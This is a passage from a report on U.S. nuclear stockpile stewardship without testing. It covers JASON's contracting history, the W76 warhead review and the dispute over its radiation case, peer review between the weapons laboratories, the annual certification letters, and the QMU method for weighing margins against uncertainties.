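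Mello's criticism is more damaging to the study's support for the department's maintenance program. Drell and colleagues called such a program essential and referred readers to the 1994 report that Mello had criticized. Besides the four veterans, the study had ten authors, and eight of them had also written the 1994 report, so they were partly endorsing their own earlier judgment. Mello thought a small technical staff, regular inspection and a modest ability to rebuild warheads would be enough, a position similar to Kidder's. The Energy Department had an interest in the more expensive program, whether or not testing continued.

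Spring accused Drell of reversing himself. By Spring's account, Drell's 1990 panel had concluded that tests were necessary, and Drell had stood by that conclusion before a Senate committee in 1992. Spring wrote that the reason for the change was "unclear".

One likely reason is that the two studies considered different tasks. The 1990 panel wanted to make warheads safer by changing them, and a changed warhead may need a test. The 1995 study examined whether the country could maintain designs it had already tested, and it assumed there would be no new ones. Someone could consistently favor tests for the first task and oppose them for the second.

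Spring also rejected that assumption. He argued that the Minuteman III missile, first deployed in 1970, would need a replacement and that building one would require nuclear tests. He did not explain why a new missile could not carry an existing warhead. Still, the assumption was a policy decision, on which JASON had no special authority. A reader could accept all of the study's physics and still support testing because he wanted new weapons.

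Spring correctly noted that the study found some value in continuing low-yield tests and allowed for withdrawal from the treaty. He left out that it ranked such tests below better maintenance and larger margins.

### Who pays for JASON

JASON depends on government contracts that another organization manages for it. The Institute for Defense Analyses and SRI International managed them in earlier years, and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation had taken over by 1995. The arrangement has nearly collapsed more than once. In May 2002 JASON ended a dispute with one defense agency by signing a $3.3 million contract with another Pentagon office. That contract lasted only until the end of the year.

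Under the later system, an official told Aftergood, the Pentagon holds a five-year umbrella contract with MITRE, and any federal agency can use it to order a JASON study. This gives JASON many customers, so it can survive angering one of them. But if the Pentagon drops the contract, the other agencies can no longer order studies.

In 2019, the Pentagon decided not to renew its contract with JASON. It had asked for bids on a new contract, but on March 28, three days before the old one expired, it canceled the competition. It offered to pay for a single study instead. Representative Jim Cooper revealed the decision at a hearing on April 9, and the Pentagon confirmed it in Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019). FAS later attributed the decision to Mike Griffin, the under secretary for research and engineering. According to Federal News Network, officials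 said they had more cost-effective ways to get scientific advice, but the outlet thought there was reason to doubt that explanation.

NNSA had its own reasons to keep JASON going, because the group had studies planned for the agency. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Cans JASON Even As Group Works Three Studies For NNSA* listed their subjects as cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and the aging of plutonium. On April 25 NNSA stepped in to support the group. A spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor*, a trade newsletter, that the agency expected to keep JASON working until January 31, 2020, but had not ruled out dropping it afterward. This support kept JASON going but made it dependent on the agency whose laboratories it was reviewing.

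That December, U.S. Congress' *Advisory Role of JASON Scientific Advisory Group* (2019), part of the annual defense bill, required the secretary of defense to seek a new arrangement with JASON that other agencies could also use. An agency that orders a study must pay the study's full cost and a share of the overhead. Before ending the arrangement, the secretary must give Congress 180 days' notice and explain where the government could get comparable advice. These rules make a sudden cancellation harder, but they do not oblige any agency to order a study. The Pentagon requested no money for JASON in its next budget, and the House added $3 million for overhead.

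MITRE, the only bidder, won a new contract in February 2021. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the contract's original ceiling as $47 million. By March 2026, agencies had placed orders worth $52.3 million. GovContractFinder's *Justification and Approval for Department of War's JASON Program* (2026) records that the Defense Department, which the title calls by its secondary name, had to raise the ceiling.

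The department then began looking for an organization to manage JASON under the next contract. Its notice of May 21, 2026, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, describes JASON as a group of about 70 scholars who meet at least four times a year. The department planned to accept bids only from federally funded research centers and university-affiliated research centers, citing the need for unbiased research. Interested organizations had until June 4 to reply.

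A Senate defense bill, as posted by BillSponsor, would return responsibility for JASON to the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which had refused to renew the contract in 2019. It would also remove the rule that sponsors pay the full cost of their studies and a share of overhead. The Pentagon would cover the overhead and could ask frequent users to contribute. JASON would then depend less on selling studies and more on the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reports that an attempt to bring the bill to the Senate floor failed on July 14, and that Congress had not enacted it by July 24.

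The department extended MITRE's umbrella contract by about five months, to August 27, 2026. However, HigherGov (2026) also lists a separate order, worth up to $7 million, for MITRE to support JASON until February 28, 2027.

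## The W76 warhead and peer review between laboratories after 1992

JASON's 1995 study covered every warhead type the government planned to keep. In 1996 the weapons laboratories began a longer and more detailed review of one type, the W76, which Los Alamos had designed for the Navy's Trident submarine missiles. Two teams, one from each design laboratory, separately assessed whether the warhead would still work.

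The W76 was an obvious choice for peer review because a flaw common to all W76s would have been very serious. Factories built about 3,400 of them between 1978 and 1987, each with a yield of 100 kilotons, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's reference page *The W76 Warhead* (2007). Broad (2005) reported in the New York Times article *A Fierce Debate on Atom Bombs From Cold War* that W76s made up 1,500 of the country's 5,000 active warheads, more than any other type. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Stockpile Stewardship Program 30-Day Review* (1999) described the W76 as part of one of the most survivable elements of the American deterrent, since submarines are hard to find and destroy. The design also left little room for error, and one senior nuclear scientist told Broad that it was "the tightest design we had."

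### Two teams and one warhead

The laboratories called the exercise dual revalidation, and the National Academies date it to 1996 and 1997. Each design laboratory teamed with its usual Sandia partners. Each team had to study the warhead's design, test history and inspection records, and decide whether the warhead still met the military's requirements. The teams also had to identify the parts that needed changing in a life-extension program, an overhaul that replaces aging parts so a warhead can serve decades longer.

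Livermore had the harder job, because it had to learn a rival's design well enough to find fault with it. The Sandia engineers were less independent of each other, because both sides again drew their component specialists mainly from Albuquerque.

Dual revalidation was the first intensive review of a complete weapon after nuclear testing ended. It helped establish the steps that NNSA later required for every life-extension program, including an independent review team from the other design laboratory. The National Academies' account does not mention any defect that either team found. Everet Beckner, who ran NNSA's weapons programs, later told Broad that the joint review had concluded the W76 "looks like a pretty good weapon".

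The laboratories did not repeat the exercise for other warheads. They switched to smaller, less formal reviews, which they considered less cumbersome. Two full teams had spent years on a single design, and the stockpile contained nine basic types.

Congress had created a panel, chaired by John Foster, to assess the stockpile. Foster was the former Livermore director who had investigated Roy Woodruff's complaint about the X-ray laser. The panel's *FY 1999 Report* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 1999) recommended "a more efficient form of Dual Revalidation" and better archiving of old data. The panel considered both urgent because the workforce was aging. A young designer who reconstructs the case for an old warhead has to ask the people who tested it how they reached their conclusions, so the review also passes on their knowledge.

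In 2001 the government assigned Livermore to refurbish the W80, a cruise missile warhead designed by Los Alamos that had failed a nuclear test at low temperature. Livermore first had to build its own computer model of the warhead and show that the model reproduced the results of past tests. Los Alamos reviewed Livermore's work several times, and responsibility for the nuclear explosive package passed to Livermore. The National Academies found elements of both peer review and competition in this process but classed it as neither. Livermore had a strong reason to be thorough because it would be responsible for anything it missed.

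### The dispute over the radiation case

Richard Morse, a physicist who had directed work on laser fusion and advanced bomb concepts at Los Alamos, left for the University of Arizona in 1976. He returned in 1996 to help assess the W76 and came to believe that the warhead would probably fail.

Morse was concerned about the radiation case, the outer shell that helps carry energy from the primary to the secondary. According to Broad, designers had saved weight by making the W76's uranium case in places not much thicker than a beer can, with a plastic backing for strength. The case had to hold together for microseconds while the primary exploded. If it deformed badly or broke up too soon, the secondary would not ignite.

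In his fusion research, Morse had studied miniature versions of such cases and documented how Rayleigh–Taylor instability, a form of turbulence, could disturb their hot, expanding material and prevent ignition. Extremely small variations in the case were enough to start the instability. He applied a similar analysis to the W76 and concluded that its case would probably fail. He told Broad that he was soon "disinvited" from the evaluation, after which he moved to Sandia. If his account is accurate, the people running the review removed its most determined critic instead of making him a formal opponent whose objections they had to answer.

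Morse raised the issue again in 2003, when the government was preparing to overhaul the W76. In March 2004 he led a group of critics at a secret meeting with laboratory and federal officials at Los Alamos. Broad counted four knowledgeable critics, of whom three were former Los Alamos scientists and one still worked there. They argued that the warhead, if not a complete dud, would probably explode with too little force to be effective. Morse called the meeting "a verbal mud-wrestling match" and said the officials had not been candid. Beckner, who also attended, said that the meeting and later analyses left him with "high confidence" in the warhead's design, construction and ability to work.

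John Fleck of the *Albuquerque Journal* then reported the dispute. Lewis (2005), in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*, noted that Fleck's articles prompted two letters, one defending the warhead and one by Morse criticizing it. Days after the first news reports, the director of Los Alamos scheduled a secret symposium on the "technical challenges" of understanding how radiation cases behave in the first microseconds of an explosion. The laboratory evidently thought the physics deserved more discussion, but scheduling the symposium was not an admission that the W76 would fail.

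### What people outside could judge

Officials pointed out that the W76 had undergone nuclear tests in Nevada. Those tests are good evidence that the design can work, but they are weaker evidence against Morse's concern. If tiny variations in the case can cause failure, a few successful tests don't show that all 3,400 warheads would work. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, an early version of the W76 had given an unexpectedly low yield after a minor design change. But Morse had drawn his conclusions partly from laser fusion, where the cases are tiny and the energy comes from a different source. A reader without access to the calculations could not tell how well his conclusions applied to a warhead.

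The two sides' interests were little help in judging who was right. NNSA was planning the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which was to replace the W76 first. Lewis observed that Morse's claims made the W76 "the perfect excuse" for anyone who wanted new warheads or a return to testing. Beckner could have used the alleged flaw to argue for a replacement, so his denial deserves some weight. But he was also responsible for assuring the country that its main submarine warhead worked. He told Broad that the W76 was "the one we worry about the most", but did not make clear how much of the worry was about its age and how much about its design.

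An unclassified workshop in March 2006 gave outsiders a little more information. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the American Association for the Advancement of Science invited current and retired weapons scientists, government officials and independent experts. Gronlund and Nelson (2006), in *Summary Report March 23, 2006 Workshop on the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, reported that all the participants agreed the existing stockpile was highly reliable. The workshop's rules did not allow Gronlund and Nelson to name the participants, so readers could not learn whether Morse or his allies were among them.

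The workshop also showed how much official confidence depended on judgment. In formal reports the laboratories had traditionally given the nuclear explosive package a reliability of 1.0, meaning that a properly built and handled device would work. Participants noted that neither nuclear tests nor routine inspections had provided a statistical basis for this number. They also discussed "performance cliffs", points beyond which a small shortfall causes a large loss of yield. The laboratories had moved most warheads further from one such cliff by changing the boost gas or replacing it more often, as JASON had suggested in 1995. But some participants said that existing warheads had other cliffs that boost gas could not address. This remark is compatible with Morse's concern but is not evidence for it, because the summary does not say which warheads or cliffs they meant.

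Even officials with clearances did not always have the relevant numbers. The watchdog group Nuclear Watch published excerpts from an official evaluation of Los Alamos in which NNSA program managers said they had not received the metrics for the W76 and W88 primaries. Without those metrics, a manager can do little more than an uncleared reader to decide between two groups of physicists.

The government kept the W76 and went ahead with its overhaul. NNSA requested $88.8 million for the replacement program for 2008, but Congress provided no money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*. The National Academies later described the overhauled warhead, the W76-1, as largely a rebuild of the original nuclear package. Officials had apparently decided that the basic design was sound. But the overhaul also gave the public reason to be careful with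 official statements about the warhead. Physics Today's *Refurbishing US nuclear warheads is now behind schedule* (2009) relayed a Los Angeles Times report that NNSA had announced the Navy's acceptance of the first refurbished W76 when the warhead was still in pieces and had not been delivered.

### A second opinion for the director

Foster's panel returned to the subject in its *FY 2003 Report to Congress* (Agnew, Foster and colleagues, 2003). The panel proposed that the laboratory responsible for a warhead make the case for certifying it, and that the director of the other design laboratory give an independent second opinion. They wanted this for every weapon in the stockpile, along with a red team to present the best argument against certification.

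In 2008 the laboratory directors and NNSA set up the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP), which was close to the panel's second opinion. Congress later authorized and funded it. As the National Academies describe it, a director first specifies questions about the safety, reliability or effectiveness of each of his laboratory's warheads. A team at the other laboratory then studies the warhead with its own methods and computer models and reports directly to that director. His own designers respond, and he considers both views when he writes his annual letter on the stockpile. For the W76, a Los Alamos warhead, a Livermore team does the modeling and reports to the Los Alamos director.

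This process depends on the laboratories having separate models. If Livermore's model shows a problem that the Los Alamos model doesn't, the two teams have to find out whether the warhead or one of the models is the cause.

Current and former directors told the National Academies that INWAP works because it has "no winner and no loser". Neither laboratory gains or loses a project because of the results, and the report is for the director's use. The reviewers therefore have little reason to exaggerate a fault, and the designers have less reason to hide one. The directors had seen the Reliable Replacement Warhead contest leave resentment behind. INWAP also gives both laboratories a working model of a warhead that they can use if a problem appears later.

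This arrangement gives up some benefits of rivalry. A Cold War designer could win work by exposing a flaw in a competitor's weapon, but an INWAP reviewer gains mainly knowledge and professional respect. Each laboratory also knows that the other will soon review its warheads, which might encourage both to be polite. The director chooses the questions, so he doesn't have to ask about the radiation case if he considers it settled. He also decides how to present the second opinion in his letter, much as Roger Batzel at Livermore decided whether Woodruff's corrections should reach the White House.

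Federal law allows a stronger form of peer review. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50 War and National Defense*, a plain-language summary, the head of NNSA may, but need not, set up "dual validation teams" of experts from a laboratory other than the one responsible for a warhead. These teams must have access to all the inspection and test data, make independent calculations and carry out experiments if necessary. The U.S. Code also requires each laboratory's red team to review and challenge the teams' evaluations, so the director is not the only person who sees them.

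### How much review the laboratories do

The best public evidence on how review works at the laboratories comes from the National Academies' 2015 study. NNSA paid for it, and all its committee members had security clearances. The committee held an open meeting in June 2014, then visited each of the three laboratories, where it could discuss classified details. It also met three experts associated with Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and spoke with Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, about Russian practice.

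The committee asked each laboratory to count the reviews of nuclear weapons systems and related science it took part in during a typical year. The count was about 800 per laboratory, or roughly three every working day. The National Academies considered this figure approximate because the laboratories had counted differently. For example, only two of the three included work on foreign weapons and nuclear forensics.

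About half of the reviews were entirely internal. At Los Alamos and Livermore, the rest were split about equally between those with participants from elsewhere in the weapons complex and those with participants from outside it. That suggests each design laboratory held around 400 internal reviews a year and 200 of each other kind. The total is a poor measure of quality because it includes everything from casual consultations to carefully managed examinations of major decisions.

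Outside the major reviews for annual assessments and life-extension programs, the two design laboratories had no documents explaining when work needed a review, who should take part, how to conduct it or what to do about the findings. A manager who did not want an outside opinion could often avoid one without breaking a rule. Sandia had better documents. It completed its written procedure on September 29, 2014, six days after the committee met there. The procedure called for broad participation by outside experts, but the committee found that reviews of components and subsystems only occasionally included them.

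### The errors that reviewers caught

In the most striking example, Sandia's staff made a mathematical error in the technical basis for a safety signal in the system that arms, fuzes and fires a warhead. Their in-house reviews missed the error, but a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems found it. The Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

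Another example was the comparison of the Los Alamos and Livermore equations of state for plutonium, which settled some old disagreements between the two laboratories. They had also disagreed about how much plutonium aging mattered. Someone with experience in nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a better way to study the question, and both laboratories adopted it.

The British reviewer and the fuel expert each helped with a problem that the insiders had not solved, though apparently neither was a peer in the committee's strict sense. The National Academies concluded that a group of insiders alone may be too close to the work to notice subtle weaknesses. The equation-of-state comparison, by contrast, needed two groups with years of experience in the same specialized field.

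British reviewers may be less useful on some warheads than on others. According to Broad, Britain built a variant of the W76 for its own submarines. British designers therefore have a strong interest in whether the warhead works and probably know a lot about it, but they may also have accepted the assumptions that came with the design.

Finding an error doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. In one case at Sandia, reviewers raised a concern but did not support it well enough to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. In other cases the Air Force or Navy decided against a recommended change, perhaps because of its cost or its effect on other systems.

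The committee found few examples in which peer review had led to a major change of course. It attributed this partly to the skill of the laboratories' staff. It also argued that designers find many of their own mistakes while preparing for a review, when they have to recalculate everything and explain it. This is plausible, but it makes the system's success hard to measure, because an error that a designer corrects before the review doesn't appear in any list of errors that reviewers caught.

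The National Academies also looked for cases in which peer review had missed a problem and reported no clear example. The safety signal seems to be such a case, at least for internal review, since Sandia's own reviewers missed the mistake. The committee apparently counted it as a success because an outside reviewer eventually found it.

### How independent the evidence and the reviewers are

The committee sent questions in advance but relied on the laboratories to choose speakers and topics. Senior managers from all three laboratories attended the meetings, which may have discouraged junior staff from describing reviews that had gone badly. The laboratories also supplied the examples of errors caught. Errors that every reviewer missed stay unknown until they cause trouble, and without nuclear tests, some errors in a nuclear package might never do so.

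Some of the committee's findings were unwelcome to the laboratories, however. The committee discovered the gap between Sandia's procedure and its practice by questioning the speakers, and it criticized the design laboratories for their lack of written guidance. Its members also knew enough to recognize a weak answer. The study is therefore good evidence that the laboratories conduct many serious reviews, but much weaker evidence of how many errors those reviews miss.

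The reviewers' independence is a longer-term concern, because the more staff and codes Los Alamos and Livermore share, the more a second calculation will repeat the first, including its mistakes. The National Academies accepted that keeping separate teams and methods would cost more, but thought the benefits would probably outweigh the cost.

Before Livermore can use its model of a Los Alamos warhead, the model has to reproduce that warhead's nuclear test results, and the Los Alamos model has to match the same results. It is therefore unsurprising when the two models agree about the conditions of past tests, even if their codes are separate. A second model is most useful for predicting something that nobody tested, such as the effect of decades of aging. Even then, the models may agree and both be wrong if they leave out the same small-scale process.

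### More work since 2015

When the National Academies finished their study, one program for a cruise missile warhead had slipped to the mid-2020s, and the Air Force and NNSA had paused a plan for warheads that both the Air Force and Navy could use. The laboratories have since become much busier. GAO has reported that NNSA is managing seven programs to modernize nuclear weapons, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. In January 2026, Salem reported in *W80-5 “just came up,” will go on SLCM-N, weapons directors say* that laboratory managers had said a new version of the W80, for a sea-launched cruise missile, was on a "more aggressive schedule".

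All these programs need reviewers from a small group of qualified people, many of whom are also designing warheads. A tight schedule makes it harder to release them to review other projects and more expensive to fix a fault they find late. The extra work should give younger designers practice in engineering and production, which the National Academies thought they badly needed.

That practice will not include nuclear tests. The committee estimated that the last staff with test experience would remain for about a decade, and that period is nearly over. According to a 2020 Department of Defense handbook, the refurbished W76 is due to be replaced in about 2045 to 2047, when its nuclear components will be 65 to 70 years old.

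## Annual certification of the stockpile without nuclear tests

The directors of the three laboratories and one military commander must each sign a yearly letter on the condition of the warhead types they are responsible for. They must also state whether the United States needs to conduct a nuclear test to resolve a doubt about its weapons. Livermore's team for the W76 reports to the director of Los Alamos because he has to sign the letter on that warhead.

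President Clinton created this annual assessment in 1995, the year he committed the country to a zero-yield test ban. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), the aim was to help ensure that the weapons stayed safe and reliable without underground tests. Congress put the procedure into law on December 2, 2002, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In December 2025 it moved the rules to the Code's *Chapter 602*, which collects the laws on the nuclear stockpile.

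### Assessing an old warhead and certifying a new one

People in the weapons program use "certify" for two different judgments. In an annual assessment, the laboratory decides whether age or a newly found defect has made a warhead type already in service less safe or less likely to work. In the stricter sense, a laboratory certifies a weapon when it vouches for a new warhead, or for an old one that an overhaul has changed. GAO distinguished between assessing the existing stockpile and certifying redesigned parts, but it also wrote that the laboratories "certify to the President" every year that the country need not resume testing.

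Certifying an altered warhead is usually harder because the old nuclear tests involved a slightly different weapon. An alteration can make a warhead fail, as a change of explosive did with the W52. According to the National Academies, the review team from the other design laboratory now joins an overhaul while engineers are still choosing among design options. Sandia also flight-tests the altered warhead on its missile or aircraft with a mock nuclear package inside. Under the U.S. Code, the laboratories must be able to certify any change to the stockpile without resuming underground tests.

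### One yearly cycle

The cycle starts with surveillance, the routine inspection and testing of warheads withdrawn from the stockpile. If inspectors find something that might affect safety or performance, the responsible laboratory opens a "significant finding investigation". Designers compare the results with records from the years of nuclear testing. A staff member quoted in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* said the laboratory's classified library holds "everything we need" for its assessment and letter.

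Each director must then submit the assessment to a red team that includes experts from the other two laboratories. The red team challenges both the assessment and any independent evaluation by the other design laboratory, and gives its findings to the director.

The director's report must cover the condition of the warheads, whether the laboratory's models and experiments are good enough to assess them, and whether the factories have adequate means of finding and fixing faults. It must also summarize the red team's findings and every significant investigation open during the year, and disclose anything that made it harder for the director to reach an accurate judgment.

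The U.S. Code requires a laboratory director who considers a nuclear test necessary to name it and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem. The director must also list any tests that would be valuable but are not necessary, describe what they would add, and judge how ready the country is to carry out both kinds of test if the president orders them. Separating necessary tests from useful ones forces directors to be clearer than either Ray Kidder or George Miller was in 1987, when they argued over what old warhead failures proved. JASON had made a similar distinction about 500-ton tests in 1995.

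The fourth report comes from the head of U.S. Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces. If a warhead has a deficiency, the commander must discuss whether another weapon or some other measure could do its job. The commander gets technical advice from a yearly review by retirees from the weapons laboratories and the nuclear forces. The National Academies understood this to be the only standing technical review of complete weapons. It had led the laboratories to do more research or closer inspection in some areas, but it lacked the technical depth of true peer review. Members of the National Academies committee who had been involved in these reviews considered them very valuable, though they were partly judging their own work.

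The reports then move up through the government on a fixed schedule.

| Deadline | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| December 1 | The three laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command | Report to the secretary of energy or defense and to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments |
| February 1 | The two secretaries | Send the president every report unchanged, with their own conclusions and any comments |
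| March 15 | The president | Forward everything to Congress, with any comments |
| March 30 | The directors and the commander | Brief the congressional defense committees themselves if the president has not forwarded the reports |

The secretaries can disagree with a director's report, but they can't edit it. Because of the March 30 briefing, a president who dislikes the reports can't keep them from Congress by doing nothing. A director who discovers a serious problem must report it to NNSA as soon as practicable rather than wait for December, and NNSA then has ten days to inform the president, the two secretaries and the defense committees.

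The public sees none of this, because everything that goes to the president and Congress must be "in classified form only". Congress chose a different rule for NNSA's detailed plan for sustaining the stockpile, which the agency must submit in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed. Under the stricter rule, if someone misrepresented a director's letter in a debate, the government would have no public version with which to correct the record, whereas it had one for JASON's 1995 study.

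### How QMU works

As designers with test experience retired, the laboratories needed a way to set out their reasoning so that others could follow and criticize it. In 2001, Los Alamos and Livermore began developing a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. The heads of their weapons programs, Bruce Goodwin of Livermore and Ray Juzaitis of Los Alamos, described it in a 2003 paper.

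Experts begin by making a "watch list" of the things that must go right for the weapon to work, and they set a threshold, or minimum acceptable value, for each. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a JASON review by Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), explained thresholds with a gasoline engine. The fuel doesn't burn if the spark has too little energy, but once the spark is strong enough to ignite it, a stronger one adds almost nothing. A graph of the engine's output against the spark's energy therefore has a steep drop, or performance cliff, near the threshold. Weapons scientists call this kind of step a gate, because to a good approximation all that matters is whether the engine gets through it.

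Scientists need thresholds because the usual way of estimating errors fails near a cliff. They normally estimate the error in an output R by multiplying the error in an input, δx, by the slope at that point, which gives (∂R/∂x) × δx. This works where the slope is nearly constant, but at the edge of a cliff the slope changes so quickly that a small input error can change R far more than estimated.

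One well-known cliff in a nuclear warhead is the minimum energy the primary needs to ignite the secondary. The margin, M, is the best estimate of the primary's energy minus that threshold. The uncertainty, U, is how far that estimate could be off. The 2003 paper called M divided by U a confidence ratio. According to GAO, Goodwin and Juzaitis wrote that the laboratories should have confidence in a weapon only if the margin "significantly" exceeded the uncertainty for every critical item, but they did not define that term.

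In an invented example, a primary must release at least 6 units of energy and the best estimate is 9, so the margin M is 9 − 6 = 3. The estimate has an uncertainty of 1.2 units from the properties of plutonium, 0.9 from the age of the explosive and 1.5 from the computer model. Scientists can add these figures, which gives a total uncertainty of 3.6, or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 2.1.

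| Rule | Combined uncertainty U | Ratio M/U |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 1.2 + 0.9 + 1.5 = 3.6 | 3 ÷ 3.6 = 0.83 |
| Root-sum-square | √(1.2² + 0.9² + 1.5²) = √4.5 ≈ 2.1 | 3 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 1.4 |

If the ratio has to be above 1, the warhead fails under simple addition and passes under root-sum-square, although the evidence is identical.

Simple addition is the cautious choice because it assumes that every error is as large as it might be and that all of them reduce the energy. Root-sum-square is reasonable if the errors are independent, because independent errors are seldom all bad at once. But errors in weapon calculations may not be independent. If the plutonium data helped to calibrate the computer model, for instance, a mistake in the data could affect both. Correlation measures this connection on a scale from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that always move together. In this example,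 the ratio falls below 1 once the correlation between each pair of errors exceeds about 0.53.

The meaning of the ratio also depends on what each uncertainty figure stands for. If 1.2, 0.9 and 1.5 are standard deviations of independent errors that follow a bell curve, a ratio of 1.4 means that the primary has about a 92 percent chance of exceeding the threshold. If each figure is instead two standard deviations, the chance is about 99.8 percent. Eardley and colleagues warned that the ratio must be much larger if extreme errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. They also defined the margin differently, subtracting U from M before dividing by U, which lowers every ratio by 1. An official therefore can't interpret "M/U = 1.4" without knowing how the margin and uncertainties were defined.

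### What JASON found

NNSA asked JASON to review QMU in the summer of 2004. Sidney Drell and Richard Garwin, who had worked on the 1995 test ban study, took part. Los Alamos and Livermore briefed the group, but Sandia did not. The main report, published in March 2005, was unclassified and had a short classified appendix.

Eardley and colleagues called QMU "highly promising" but unfinished. In detailed briefings on several weapons, they learned that M/U was between 2 and 10 for most of the possible failures the laboratories had studied. One component of one weapon had an unsatisfactory ratio. The laboratory responded with a design change that would raise that ratio considerably but slightly lower the ratio of another part. This case is the best public evidence that QMU helps laboratories find and repair specific weaknesses.

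The people using QMU disagreed about what it was. Managers generally saw it as a way to set priorities and explain the laboratories' science to decision-makers. Some scientists, but not all, considered statistics fundamental to it. Some senior designers feared it would make their younger colleagues rely on simulations instead of studying the old test data. Some younger designers worried it would commit them to an endless search for numbers that nobody could provide. JASON recommended that the two weapons chiefs write a new, authoritative definition.

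JASON was also more cautious than the Los Alamos employee about the old test records, which it thought might contain less information than scientists now needed to assess the stockpile. Only a few underground tests examined any given function of a given weapon, and most tests recorded only broad results such as yield. The laboratories therefore have to estimate many uncertainties from simulations and expert judgment, and a ratio calculated from such estimates can look more objective than it is. For this reason, JASON distinguished reliability, which scientists may be able to calculate, from the confidence the president needs, which no single number can provide.

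QMU also can't account for a failure that nobody has put on the list. JASON did not want this problem to stall the work, because anyone could reject any alternative to nuclear testing by appealing to "unknown unknowns". It argued that by then designers understood almost everything about nuclear weapons at least qualitatively. That is reasonable in practice, but the W84's unexplained low yield gives some reason for doubt. Listing possible failures would at least help critics such as Richard Morse, who could ask whether the W76's radiation case was on the list and what margin the laboratory had calculated for it.

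### GAO's comparison of the laboratories

GAO examined QMU between August 2004 and December 2005 and found that the two design laboratories used it differently. For the W80, Livermore started from a list of ways the warhead might fail. For the W76, Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and defined the conditions the weapon had to meet at each stage. The laboratories also calculated and combined uncertainties differently.

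Livermore showed GAO how it had combined the uncertainties in the W80 primary's ability to drive the secondary. Its officials acknowledged that their method had limited scientific support and said they were working on better ones. They were comfortable giving a single ratio because they thought their weapons had large margins. Los Alamos preferred not to give one for the W76, partly because the Defense Department might think QMU was more formal than it was. The concern was sensible, but the decision left officials without a ratio for the W76, which had less room for error than the W80.

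NNSA replied that the laboratories' approaches were complementary and that such differences were one reason to have two design laboratories. That is a good argument when both laboratories study the same warhead. But if Livermore uses one method on the W80 and Los Alamos uses another on the W76, an official comparing the results may mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the warheads. GAO wanted the laboratories to understand their differences and reconcile them where necessary.

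Livermore and Los Alamos officials said that Sandia didn't need QMU because it could test its parts hundreds of times and use ordinary statistics. Sandia's officials answered that they could not afford that many tests of every part and could not test any of them in a nuclear explosion. They said they had used their own version of QMU for years and complained that the other laboratories had left them out.

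In 2004, NNSA's own science council said it had seen no method, even in principle, for combining the separate margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that a nuclear package would work. Los Alamos and Livermore answered that they did not try to calculate this probability and only checked that each margin was larger than its uncertainty. A weapon can pass all of these checks and still be less dependable than they suggest. If it had to pass ten independent gates, with a 99 percent chance of passing each, it would succeed only about 90 percent of the time.

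GAO also criticized NNSA's management. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10 percent complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show how they had measured this. The work was due to continue until 2014 in one planning document, but to be completed by 2010 in the budget request.

### What the laboratories fixed

NNSA disputed some of GAO's recommendations and said that the laboratories were already using QMU effectively. But it agreed that the laboratories needed a common technical approach and that NNSA should manage the work better. It was already drafting a plan to coordinate research on primaries, and Los Alamos and Livermore were writing a new definition of QMU without Sandia. Sandia published its own framework in December 2007 in *Toward a More Rigorous Application of Margins and Uncertainties* (Diegert, Klenke and colleagues, 2007).

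The National Research Council, which advises Congress on science, then reviewed QMU again in *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology for Assessing and Certifying* (2009). The report covered the differences among the laboratories, the use of QMU in the annual assessment, and whether applying it to the Reliable Replacement Warhead could make a return to testing less likely. Its main finding about QMU, in the chapter *Use of the QMU Methodology*, was that it is "a sound and valuable framework" for evaluating confidence in the stockpile.

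This was a stronger endorsement than JASON had given four years earlier, and QMU has since become routine. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship*, a later Livermore paper, describes it as a principal measure of how nuclear weapons perform. It also describes Livermore's QMU as mainly an assessment of physics, whereas Sandia had extended the idea to its own engineering. Even a sound framework can allow different ways of combining uncertainties, so officials still need to know which one produced a given ratio.

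### What a director's signature adds

Supporters of the annual letters can argue that a signature makes a secret judgment more credible, because a named person has to answer for it. If a warhead turns out to be defective, the director can't claim that he wasn't consulted. The U.S. Code also forbids anyone to punish or restrain a laboratory director for giving the president, the National Security Council or Congress his professional views on the stockpile. The same protection covers the heads of the weapons factories and the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council.

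The present rule protects the laboratory directors but not the people who work for them. In the X-ray laser dispute, it would have protected Roger Batzel, Livermore's director, from the White House, but it would not have helped his subordinate Roy Woodruff against him. A red team member today is in a similar position. The director sets up the team, receives its findings and summarizes them for the president and Congress. The law requires him to discuss the findings, but he chooses how to present them, as he does with a second opinion from the other laboratory.

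The director also runs the laboratory whose work he is judging. Reporting a problem might embarrass the laboratory, but it might also bring in more money, so his position doesn't necessarily make him too optimistic. The head of Strategic Command has a different interest, because he may have to rely on the weapons and does not manage the laboratories. This makes his signature a useful second check, although some of his technical advisers used to work at the laboratories.

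A laboratory director's signed letter is good evidence that a warhead works only if the director would have written something different about a bad one. Members of Congress with clearances can look for signs of this by checking whether directors have reported problems before and whether they were right, but the public can't because the letters are secret.

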